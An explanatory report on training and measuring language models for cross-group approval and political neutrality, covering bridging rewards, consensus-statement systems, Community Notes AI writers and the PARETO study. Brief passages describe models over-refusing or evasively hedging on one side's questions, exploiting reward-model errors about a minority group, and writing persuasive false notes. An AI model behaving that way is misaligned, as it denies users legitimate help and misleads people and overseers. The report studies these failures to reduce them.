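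Suppose opinions of an answer follow a bell curve and the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of opinions exceed the low threshold and 16% exceed the high one, the mean is 1 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 4. The paper proves that two thresholds are always enough to identify the mean and spread of such a curve.

The labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, so the spread partly reflects automated scores and may not measure disagreement between people.

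With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the three versions with thresholds scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model without thresholds scored 73.2%. On PPE-P, two of the versions with thresholds scored 56.3% and 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares.

The team then used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a language model on some of these reward models, and scored its answers to 500 new prompts with a separate, larger reward model. The scores soon fell under the majority-label Bradley–Terry model and the spread model without thresholds, but stayed high under the versions with thresholds. The larger reward model could share some of the smaller ones' errors, and no people judged the answers to check its scores.

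In a related test, the system chose among several answers by comparing a low percentile of each answer's predicted bell curve instead of its mean. Lower percentiles led to better choices. In the running example, opinions of the X-sided answer have a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.32, while opinions of the balanced answer have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0. At the 40th percentile, the X-sided answer scores 0.66 and the balanced answer still scores 0.70, so the system would choose the balanced one.

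A spread doesn't show who disagrees, however, so a developer who wants to protect group Y in particular still needs group predictions.

### Consensus statements for small groups

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted each person's rating and combined the predictions afterwards. Their system at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, wrote statements that a small group might agree on. It worked as follows:

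1. Each member of a group of four or five wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model read one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that person would agree. It did this for every person and every candidate.
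4. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate into a group score.
5. The group saw the candidate with the highest score, and each member rated its quality and their agreement with it on seven-point scales.

In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups, and 1,524 of them contributed training data. The team wrote 152 questions by hand, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, and kept 2,922 after removing unsuitable ones. It set aside 302 of these for a separate test on topics absent from training.

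The researchers trained the language model and the reward model in two rounds. They fine-tuned the language model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6, but ignored agreement at this stage so that the candidates would keep a range of positions. For the reward model, each participant rated six statements, which produced up to 15 pairwise comparisons. The system had written some of the statements without using that participant's opinion, so the training data included statements that did not account for the rater's view.

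The welfare function has a setting for inequality aversion. At 0 it gives the mean of the predicted scores, at 1 the geometric mean, and at infinity the minimum. A group of four X members and one Y member reproduces the running example. For this group, the X-sided answer wins at 0 and the balanced answer wins above about 0.34. The researchers could change this setting without retraining because the system only ranked finished statements.

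The rules for combining scores rely on the assumption that one person's score means the same as another's. The main tests used the mean, which depends less on this assumption than the minimum does. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the resulting statements to those from a Chinchilla model that was given instructions but not fine-tuned. The advantage over the fine-tuned model without the ranking step was much smaller, though still statistically significant. The participants initially disagreed on about half the questions. In 40.8% of those cases, the system produced at least one statement that every group member agreed with to some degree.

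Another test compared the statements with the other members' written opinions. The table shows how often participants gave the AI's text the higher rating.

| Comparison | Topics seen in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement against average opinion | 78% | 76% |
| Best statement against best opinion | 65% | 59.5% |

People wrote those opinions to express their own views, not to win agreement, so the comparison doesn't show that the system beats a person trying to write a compromise.

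The statements depended on the opinions given to the system, rather than being pleasant enough to earn high ratings from any group. To check this, the researchers looked at statements based on only three or four of a group's five opinions. Members whose opinions the system had left out gave agreement ratings 0.47 points lower than the others. Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which could be chance. People whose opinions are missing from the input are therefore likely to be less satisfied with the result.

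Changing the welfare function did not reliably change the average agreement or the agreement of the least satisfied member. The candidates may already have been compromises, in which case every welfare function would pick a similar one. The study shows that a developer can separate the welfare function from the predictions, but it gives no evidence that the choice of function matters in practice.

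### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind developed this approach into the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Its reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose a winner, so scores no longer have to be comparable between people. The system also adds a round in which participants criticise the winning statement, after which it writes new candidates and chooses among them in the same way.

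More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The lead is modest, but the mediators' statements are a more relevant comparison than personal opinions because the mediators were also trying to find common ground.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this process addresses fairness too late. The election can only choose among statements the language model has already written. If none of them reflects a minority's main concern, no voting rule can add it, so the model has some control over which options are available.

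Their alternative applies a fairness rule, maximin, while the system writes. A language model represents each participant and gives a probability for every possible next word. Suppose one continuation has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05 under two participants' models, and another has 0.3 under both. Maximin selects the second because its lowest probability is higher. For each participant, the method adds up the log probabilities over the whole statement, and it searches for the text with the highest total for the least satisfied participant.

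Blair and Larson report that this search improves worst-case alignment compared with the Habermas Machine. They measured alignment using language models to represent people, so the result doesn't show that real participants would prefer the statements. Without a correction for length, the score also favours short statements, because log probabilities are never positive and each extra word can only lower the total.

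They also propose a lottery over complete statements, which maximises the product of the participants' expected benefits. In the running example, with approval as the benefit, the lottery would choose the balanced answer 77% of the time and the X-sided one 23%. Expected approval would be 0.75 in group X and 0.56 in group Y. No set of participants could make all its members better off by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. If group Y controlled 20% and put it all on the Y-sided answer, its members' expected approval would be only 0.18.

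### Collective Constitutional AI

Developers can also use cross-group approval to choose the principles for training, instead of using it to score individual answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested this in their 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They cast around 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements, and Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups.

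The team kept statements with high group-informed consensus, the Polis score that requires support from every group, and turned them into a written constitution. Anthropic then used its existing constitutional training method, in which a language model revises its own answers to follow the principles and an AI judge compares pairs of answers against them. The judge's choices train a reward model, which trains the policy. Human raters help choose the principles, but the AI judge decides how to apply them to each answer.

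The team compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The model guided by public input showed less bias across nine social categories in a standard test, and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse.

This approach needs far fewer ratings than a reward model for individual answers, and anyone can read the resulting principles. But people who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires. Both groups might support balanced information, yet dispute whether a particular answer is balanced. The selection rule also left out principles that divided the groups, such as those about whether a chatbot should put individual liberty or the common good first, so the constitution gives the AI judge little guidance on those disputes.

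### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a way to train a language model on the kind of approval that Community Notes rewards. Three of the nine researchers work on Community Notes at X, which publishes the ratings such a model would learn from.

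Under the proposal, a language model writes a note, and a reward model predicts how different types of rater would judge it. The reward is the note's expected item intercept, calculated from these predictions. Li and colleagues considered predicting the bridging score directly, but favoured predicting the ratings first.

In the running example, one simulated rater could represent group X and a second could represent group Y. With the anchor midway between them, accurate predictions would give the X-sided answer a reward of 0 and the balanced answer 0.2. If the reward model predicted that Y would rate the X-sided answer 0.5 instead of 0.1, the two answers would get the same reward. The model is likely to make larger errors about Y than about X, because Y supplies only a quarter as many ratings.

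The paper doesn't specify which types of rater to simulate. This choice sets the anchor, and moving the anchor can put the X-sided answer ahead even if every prediction is correct.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to raise this score would quickly settle on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style, framing or line of research, and having the model learn from notes that people write. Unusual notes aren't necessarily better, so human raters would still have to judge which ones are useful.

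They also warn that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are false. A capable model could find sources that seem to support almost any claim, so raters might miss the error. One remedy is to show raters a debate in which one AI system attacks a note's evidence and another defends it. This would help in training only if raters saw such debates when giving the ratings that the reward model learns from.

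Community Notes has another safeguard, since X doesn't display a note until human raters have approved it. Li and colleagues want people to keep making that decision, though they acknowledge that AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. They propose grouping near-identical notes and showing raters a varied selection. A chatbot lacks this safeguard because its answer reaches the user before anyone can rate it.

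Li and colleagues report no training run, and nobody appears to have published a completed one as of early October 2026. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a run that took place, but its reward comes from citations. The researchers trained one model to predict which of two items the scientific community would receive better, then used its choices to train a second model. Citations measure total attention, so an item can score well without support from people who usually disagree with each other.

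### AI note writers on X

AI accounts already write Community Notes that people rate, which provides some evidence about whether machine-written text can win approval across groups. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

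Community members rated this writer's notes, but their ratings weren't used to train it. Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. The instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum. The researchers improved the process during development by checking its output for recurring faults.

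The AI notes received better ratings on average. The table shows their estimated advantage over human notes on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

| Raters | Advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

The advantage of AI notes over human notes almost disappears among right-leaning raters. Another version of the model uses each rater's exact position on the axis, and its coefficients imply that human notes get higher ratings than AI notes among raters beyond about 0.55 on the right. AI notes can therefore get higher ratings overall without appealing equally to both sides.

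X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. X lets AI accounts write notes only after enough users have flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and early notes attract more ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones, though the difference in how many qualified for display could be due to chance.

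R Street Institute found the opposite pattern in display rates. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political topics, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. But this analysis compares AI and human notes on different posts, and AI accounts may have chosen posts that were easier to correct. Human contributors also write notes saying that a post isn't misleading, which X doesn't allow AI accounts to do.

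X hasn't disclosed which models most of these accounts use, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were trained on community ratings. One operator has said he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric after his first version produced too many poor notes. He made this design change himself, so it doesn't show that a model was trained on ratings.

Raters in both studies criticized AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes. Some AI notes corrected jokes or opinions as if they were factual claims. A reward model that only compares notes with one another would miss this fault, because it never compares a note with having no note at all.

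In February 2026, X tested a way to use ratings more directly in writing Community Notes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), a contributor can request a Collaborative Note, which Grok drafts. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a revision is an improvement. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described this as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". The ratings help revise the note, but the announcement does not describe using them to train Grok.

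### Over-optimising a bridging score

A policy trained on a predicted bridging score gets extra reward for any answer the reward model overrates. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers is enough to cause this. Suppose a system chooses among 16 answers, each with true approval of 0.7 from both groups. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for X and 0.10 for Y, which has fewer ratings. The answer with the highest predicted intercept will have an average predicted approval of 0.74 from X and 0.86 from Y.

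Four-fifths of that overestimate concerns the smaller group, so the policy's answers may appear to please Y when the policy is only exploiting errors about Y. Reinforcement learning searches through many more answers than this and also makes overrated ones more common. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this process but doesn't correct the errors.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how the problem can grow during training, although it studies a different task. One model proposes research ideas and another predicts how well they will work. When the researchers never updated the predictor, the gap between predicted and real rewards rose sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 by step 96. When they recalibrated it against real results, the gap stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128.

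A bridging score can be checked against new human ratings. The developer can pause training at intervals, have both groups rate the policy's latest answers, and update the reward model. Extra ratings from group Y are the most useful, since most of the error is likely to concern that group. Scoring answers by a low percentile of predicted approval may also help, because it lowers the reward for answers the reward model is unsure about.

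New ratings don't help when both groups believe a persuasive falsehood or really approve of a bland answer, because the reward model already predicts their ratings correctly. In those cases, the reward has to take account of separate fact checks and ratings of informativeness.

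## Checking whether both sides approve of the result

After training, the developer should show the model's answers to people from each group who did not provide ratings for training. The prompts should also be new, since a model may do well only on topics covered in training.

### What to measure

The basic measurement is each group's average approval, which the developer can use to calculate the gap between the groups and identify the approval of the less satisfied one. The developer should also count refusals for each side's questions, because a model that refuses most of one side's questions favours the other side, even if its other answers are balanced. The developer also needs separate fact checks and ratings of informativeness to catch false or bland answers that both sides like.

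Four possible answers to the contested question in the invented example show why the gap is a poor measure by itself.

| Answer | Approval in X | Approval in Y | Gap | Lowest approval | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Evasive | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Leaning towards Y | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

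The two groups give the same approval rating to three of the answers, including a refusal that both dislike. The answer leaning towards Y has the largest gap in approval, but group X still rates it twice as high as the refusal. Ranking the answers by the approval of whichever group likes them less puts the refusal last but the evasive answer first, and the problem with the evasive answer shows up only in its informativeness rating.

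An average gap can hide the fact that a model favours X on some topics and Y on others, as can the group averages in MaxMin-RLHF. Measuring the size of the gap on each topic avoids this, but sampling error then inflates the result. If 100 raters from each group accept or reject an answer, and true approval is 70% in both groups, the measured gap would still average about 5 percentage points. The developer would need about 1,370 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 70% and 65%.

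### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of political neutrality that rules out the refusal. The definition uses the Pareto frontier, the set of answers for which no alternative would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, called the point of maximum equal approval, is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap between the two groups' approval.

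In the running example, both groups approve of the balanced answer more than the refusal, so the refusal isn't on the frontier. The X-sided, balanced and Y-sided answers are all on it, and the balanced one has the smallest gap. But if the evasive answer were available, it would remove the balanced answer from the frontier and be chosen instead. The definition excludes answers that both sides dislike, but can still select a bland one that both sides like.

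Stray and colleagues also consider measuring imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or using the maximin rule on the frontier. They expect the choice to matter little in theory, because small changes in wording should produce a nearly continuous range of approval scores. If some answers favour one side and others favour the other, a continuous frontier has exactly one point of equal approval, and all three methods select it.

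With only a few answers to choose from, the methods can disagree. Suppose one answer scores 0.80 with X and 0.70 with Y, and another scores 0.69 and 0.71. The gap and the ratio both favour the second, while maximin favours the first. Choosing the second lowers the score with X by 0.11 and raises the score with Y by only 0.01.

### The PARETO study

To test their definition, Stray and colleagues collected ratings from Americans and released them as the PARETO dataset. They chose 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty, that divide Americans mainly over values. The ten prompts for each issue ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it and were drawn almost entirely from Reddit posts.

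Each of the 200 prompts had eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with the trade-offs, without taking a side. The researchers varied which side came first.

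The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer and the AI that produced it, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "agree" to 0.75 and "strongly agree" to 1, so a score of 0.70 means that the average rating was just below "agree", not that 70% of people approved.

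| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Maximum equal approval (% of issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60 |

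On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both, while the best answers on abortion and healthcare scored lower. The balanced answer came closest to equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type did so on more than three.

For four of the five models, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT. On school vouchers and hate speech, however, conservatives approved of most default answers more than liberals did. Approval was also lower for politically charged prompts than for neutral ones, so a test that uses only neutral survey questions may overstate how well a model does.

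Grok's default answers are a real example of the gap's weakness as a measure. Their average gap was as small as that of the balanced answers, but both sides gave them about 0.08 less approval. They were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue in 20. Grok also leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, which made its average look more even.

The overall results are more reliable than those for any single issue. About 190 people rated each type of answer on each issue, or roughly 95 from each side if the sides were equal. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance may have decided some of the closer comparisons. The definition also applies to a single prompt, but each individual answer had only about 19 raters. An issue could therefore look balanced on average even if some of its ten answers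 favor one side and some favor the other.

### The cost of balance

A balanced model might still lose users if people much prefer one that agrees with them. In PARETO, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals when the answer was balanced instead of on the participant's own side. Stray and colleagues report an average loss of under 10% for both sides.

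Approval fell far more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to any mention of the other side. The balanced answers followed the same format on every issue, which supports this explanation, though one side's paragraph could still have contained weaker arguments.

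Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell much less, by at most 2% on average. People may therefore see a balanced answer as fair even when they would rather read their own side's case. But they also rated answers arguing only for their side about as fair as balanced ones. Agreement with the various statements correlated strongly, so fairness ratings probably reflect political agreement too.

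Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, compared with 14% for one-sided answers and 7% for default ones. Participants also explained what they liked or disliked about each answer, and a language model sorted their comments by theme. Poor clarity was a complaint in 20% of comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, compared with 10% for default answers. Of the people who liked balanced answers, 9% praised them for taking a reasoned position, compared with 20% of those who liked default answers.

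### Dividing people by issue

PARETO compared people who disagreed about the issue in question, instead of comparing Democrats with Republicans. Participants' reported positions support this choice. In a principal component analysis, the main axis was liberal–conservative, but a second axis accounted for almost as much variation, and positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to it. The relative size of the axes is uncertain because each participant answered only four of the 20 questions, so most of the data were missing.

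Most participants took the liberal side on at least one of their four issues and the conservative side on at least one other, so sorting them by party would have put many people on the wrong side of particular issues. As with the inferred axes in Community Notes, a developer should check which division matters for each topic.

The study's division into two sides is still a simplification. The position questions offered two options, so people who were undecided or held a third view had to pick a side. Including them could make the two sides' average ratings look more alike than they would if only people with firm views were counted.

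### Limits of PARETO

All participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, and they were younger and more often female than the US population. The researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives. Each person read a short reply to someone else's question, so the results don't show how people react when a chatbot answers their own question or continues a long conversation.

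The study excludes purely factual disputes, where one side may be wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so another model following the same instructions might do better or worse.

Stray and colleagues got similar approval from both sides using only detailed instructions for balanced answers, without training a model on the ratings. A developer who trains on approval should therefore compare the trained model with the same model before training, given such instructions. If raters like both equally, the training has added little beyond making the instructions unnecessary.

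### Other measures of neutrality

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study of perceived slant, the direction in which readers think an answer leans. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge them. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in answers from all eight companies' models, and Democrats in answers from seven companies' models. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, users saw less bias and were more willing to trust the answers.

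However, readers might see no slant in a refusal, so a low slant score doesn't mean that an answer is useful. Hall acknowledges that it doesn't mean the answer is accurate either.

Another approach counts the viewpoints an answer includes. OvertonScore, from a 2026 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues with 1,208 participants, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as legitimate. Stray and colleagues describe the score as the proportion of those opinions that appear in the answer. They object that it rises whenever an answer adds another opinion, even if the addition lowers approval on one side or makes the answer too long to read.

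Coverage can also reward invented positions unless a second measure accounts for them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs it with validity:

coverage = supported views included / all supported views

validity = supported views included / all views included

If people hold four views on an issue and an answer lists those four plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 67%. An answer that lists only two of the four views has 50% coverage and 100% validity.

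*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models that covered more views, as measured by OvertonScore, tended to seem less politically neutral (a moderate negative correlation).

Anthropic aims for Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It tests this with pairs of requests from opposing political sides. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, a trade-press report on the test, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and AI graders judged even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views and refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Grok 4 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

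Such small differences could depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders and suggests that Claude gives more weight to whether two answers match in substance and presentation. Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition or measure, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that scores realistic ChatGPT conversations for several kinds of bias. The test began with US English and excludes answers that use web search.

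These tests are cheap to repeat because they need no new human raters each time a model changes. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for not measuring what people think of the answers and for considering only the US liberal–conservative divide.

The measures test different things, so the same behaviour can pass one and fail another. The table shows the likely results for four kinds of behaviour.

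| Behaviour | Perceived slant | Coverage | Paired requests | Equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both sides' requests | Pass | Fail | Pass on symmetry, fail on refusals | Fail |
| Argues for whichever side the user requests | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lists ten views at length | Pass | Pass | Pass | May fail if readers dislike the length |
| Gives the two main sides a paragraph each | Pass | Partial if other views exist | Pass | Pass |

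The second row doesn't necessarily describe a fault. Someone preparing for a debate may want the strongest case for one side, and a model that writes equally good essays for both sides treats its users fairly. Equal approval is a better test when users ask an open question or want to know what the dispute is about.

### Auditing the reward model

If the trained model favours one side, the developer needs to know whether the reward model caused this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) audited seven public reward models with survey questions. Each model scored every possible reply to a question, and Yang converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Yang treated these percentages as the model's opinions and compared them with real people's replies.

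Suppose a reward model gives the replies "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" scores of 1, 0 and −1. The conversion turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, the two distributions are fairly close, and Yang's measure gives an alignment of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

The main data came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from US opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. The reward models differed in how closely they matched people's opinions overall, but the order of the groups from best matched to worst tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They did worse on some religious groups and on people with more extreme political views.

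That last pattern may partly reflect the method. A reward model that gives all replies similar scores produces nearly equal percentages, which will look closer to a group with divided opinions than to one whose members mostly agree. Short survey replies also differ from the full answers that a reward model scores in training. The study shows that preferences can differ along group lines, but it doesn't measure how much they would change a trained language model. The seven reward models date from around 2023, so newer ones may differ.

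Yang found no evidence that adding instructions or examples to the prompt could steer a reward model away from its biases, so telling a reward model to judge as a member of group Y may not reproduce Y's ratings.

A developer could more directly audit a reward model that predicts group approval by comparing its predictions with fresh ratings. PARETO's 1,600 answers could be used for this in US politics. If the model predicts 0.70 approval from both sides for a set of balanced answers and the real figures are 0.68 and 0.50, the developer has found an error that training would exploit. The developer would need to combine many answers, since each has few ratings.

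### Partisan patterns inside a neutral model

A language model that gives balanced answers may still be able to write as a partisan. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. The study used a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A classifier learned this direction from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

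Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and measured their positions along that direction. The positions spanned 1.75 in the original model and 0.40 in the trained one. The original model completed the abortion sentence with advocacy, while the trained model's completion described the subject as complex and summarised both sides' arguments.

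Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Five features corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These were sometimes active in the original model, but none was active in the trained model on any of the 84 prompts. When Tam strengthened two of them, the original model wrote partisan text, but the trained model's answers stayed balanced.

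The partisan direction remained in the trained model. In earlier work, strengthening it had made the same model produce partisan text. Tam concludes that training had disconnected partisan knowledge from the model's ordinary answers without removing it, and warns that a conversation revealing the user's politics might reconnect the two. The study didn't test such conversations, but a developer can by having users state their side before asking a question.

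The evidence comes from one small model, trained with direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. The classifier learned the partisan direction from the trained version, so positions along that direction don't reliably measure partisanship in the original model. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect other changes in how the model represents text.

### Consistency training

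Sometimes bias is visible only when a model's answers to two matching requests are compared. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a broad critique of Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines and movements. Either reply might seem reasonable by itself, but the model applied a different standard to each religion.

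The researchers built 50 pairs of topics from opposing sides of US and Western politics, such as socialism and capitalism. They used two measures, with a language model as the judge:

- Sentiment consistency compares the tone and framing of the two answers in a pair.
- Helpfulness consistency scores how directly and fully each answer meets the request.

A model that hedges on everything can do well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while one that readily argues whatever the user requests can do the reverse.

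The training reward combined balance and helpfulness. For balance, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and gave the highest reward to answers that the judge placed midway between them. They multiplied this by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer received a low reward even if its tone was balanced. They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts.

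| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% |

Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is an average over all answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A score of 51.6% could mean that both sides got equal help or that one side got nearly all of it. At 95.1%, the two sides' averages can differ by at most about 10 points, so the trained model must help both sides fairly evenly.

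Instructions alone worked less well on these measures. Anthropic's even-handedness instructions raised Claude models' sentiment consistency but lowered their helpfulness consistency by a similar amount.

Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training rewards and GPT-5.5 judged the results, which reduces the risk that the model only learned to match one judge's preferences. But both judges are language models and may apply similar standards of balance. If the generated left-leaning answers were more extreme than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would be off-centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the generated answers for it, but they didn't test answers that people had written and labelled.

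No human raters judged the trained model, so the study doesn't show whether either side would approve of it more. PARETO includes human ratings but no trained model. Showing PARETO's participants answers from both versions of Qwen3-14B would have tested whether more consistent treatment also leads to more equal approval.

### False balance

Giving two sides equal space can mislead readers when the evidence favours one of them. A few PARETO participants complained about this, including one who wrote that school vouchers did not have two legitimate sides. Among comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% mentioned false balance, compared with 6% for default answers. Few people disliked balanced answers that strongly, so these complaints amount to about 0.4% of all ratings of balanced answers. This low figure is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because readers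 who don't know that a claim is false can't complain about it.

Stray and colleagues reply that the issues they address depend on values, which facts alone can't settle. They also argue that most real controversies mix facts and values, because people disagree about which sources to trust and what the facts imply. For disputes with a factual part, they expect equal approval to encourage accuracy, because each side would object to misleading arguments from the other. Those objections would lower approval of a misleading answer and favour a more honest one.

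Whether this works depends on what raters notice and which answers are available. Suppose group Y holds a false belief about a policy's effects. An answer that presents the belief as a reasonable view gets an approval of 0.65 from both groups. A second answer, which corrects the belief but takes Y's underlying concern seriously, gets 0.70 from X and 0.60 from Y. The misleading answer wins because there is no gap between the groups' approval of it. If X's raters recognise the error and their approval of that answer falls below 0.55, the gap exceeds 0.10 and the accurate answer wins. If they don't recognise it, or nobody has written the second answer, the misleading one can still win.

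Stray and colleagues leave the effect on accuracy to future research. Testing whether the responses with the most equal approval are also the most accurate would need factual disputes with known answers, raters from both sides and a separate check of each claim.

A related problem is deciding which views to include. The researchers suggest including a position when enough people hold it, even if others find it implausible, with exceptions such as incitement to imminent violence. The method they cite selects a fixed number of positions and guarantees a like-minded group representation if its share of the population is at least one divided by that number. Group Y, with 20%, would be guaranteed representation with five positions but not with four.

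Counting supporters makes sense for values but not for factual claims, so fact-checkers should correct any errors before the two groups rate the answers.
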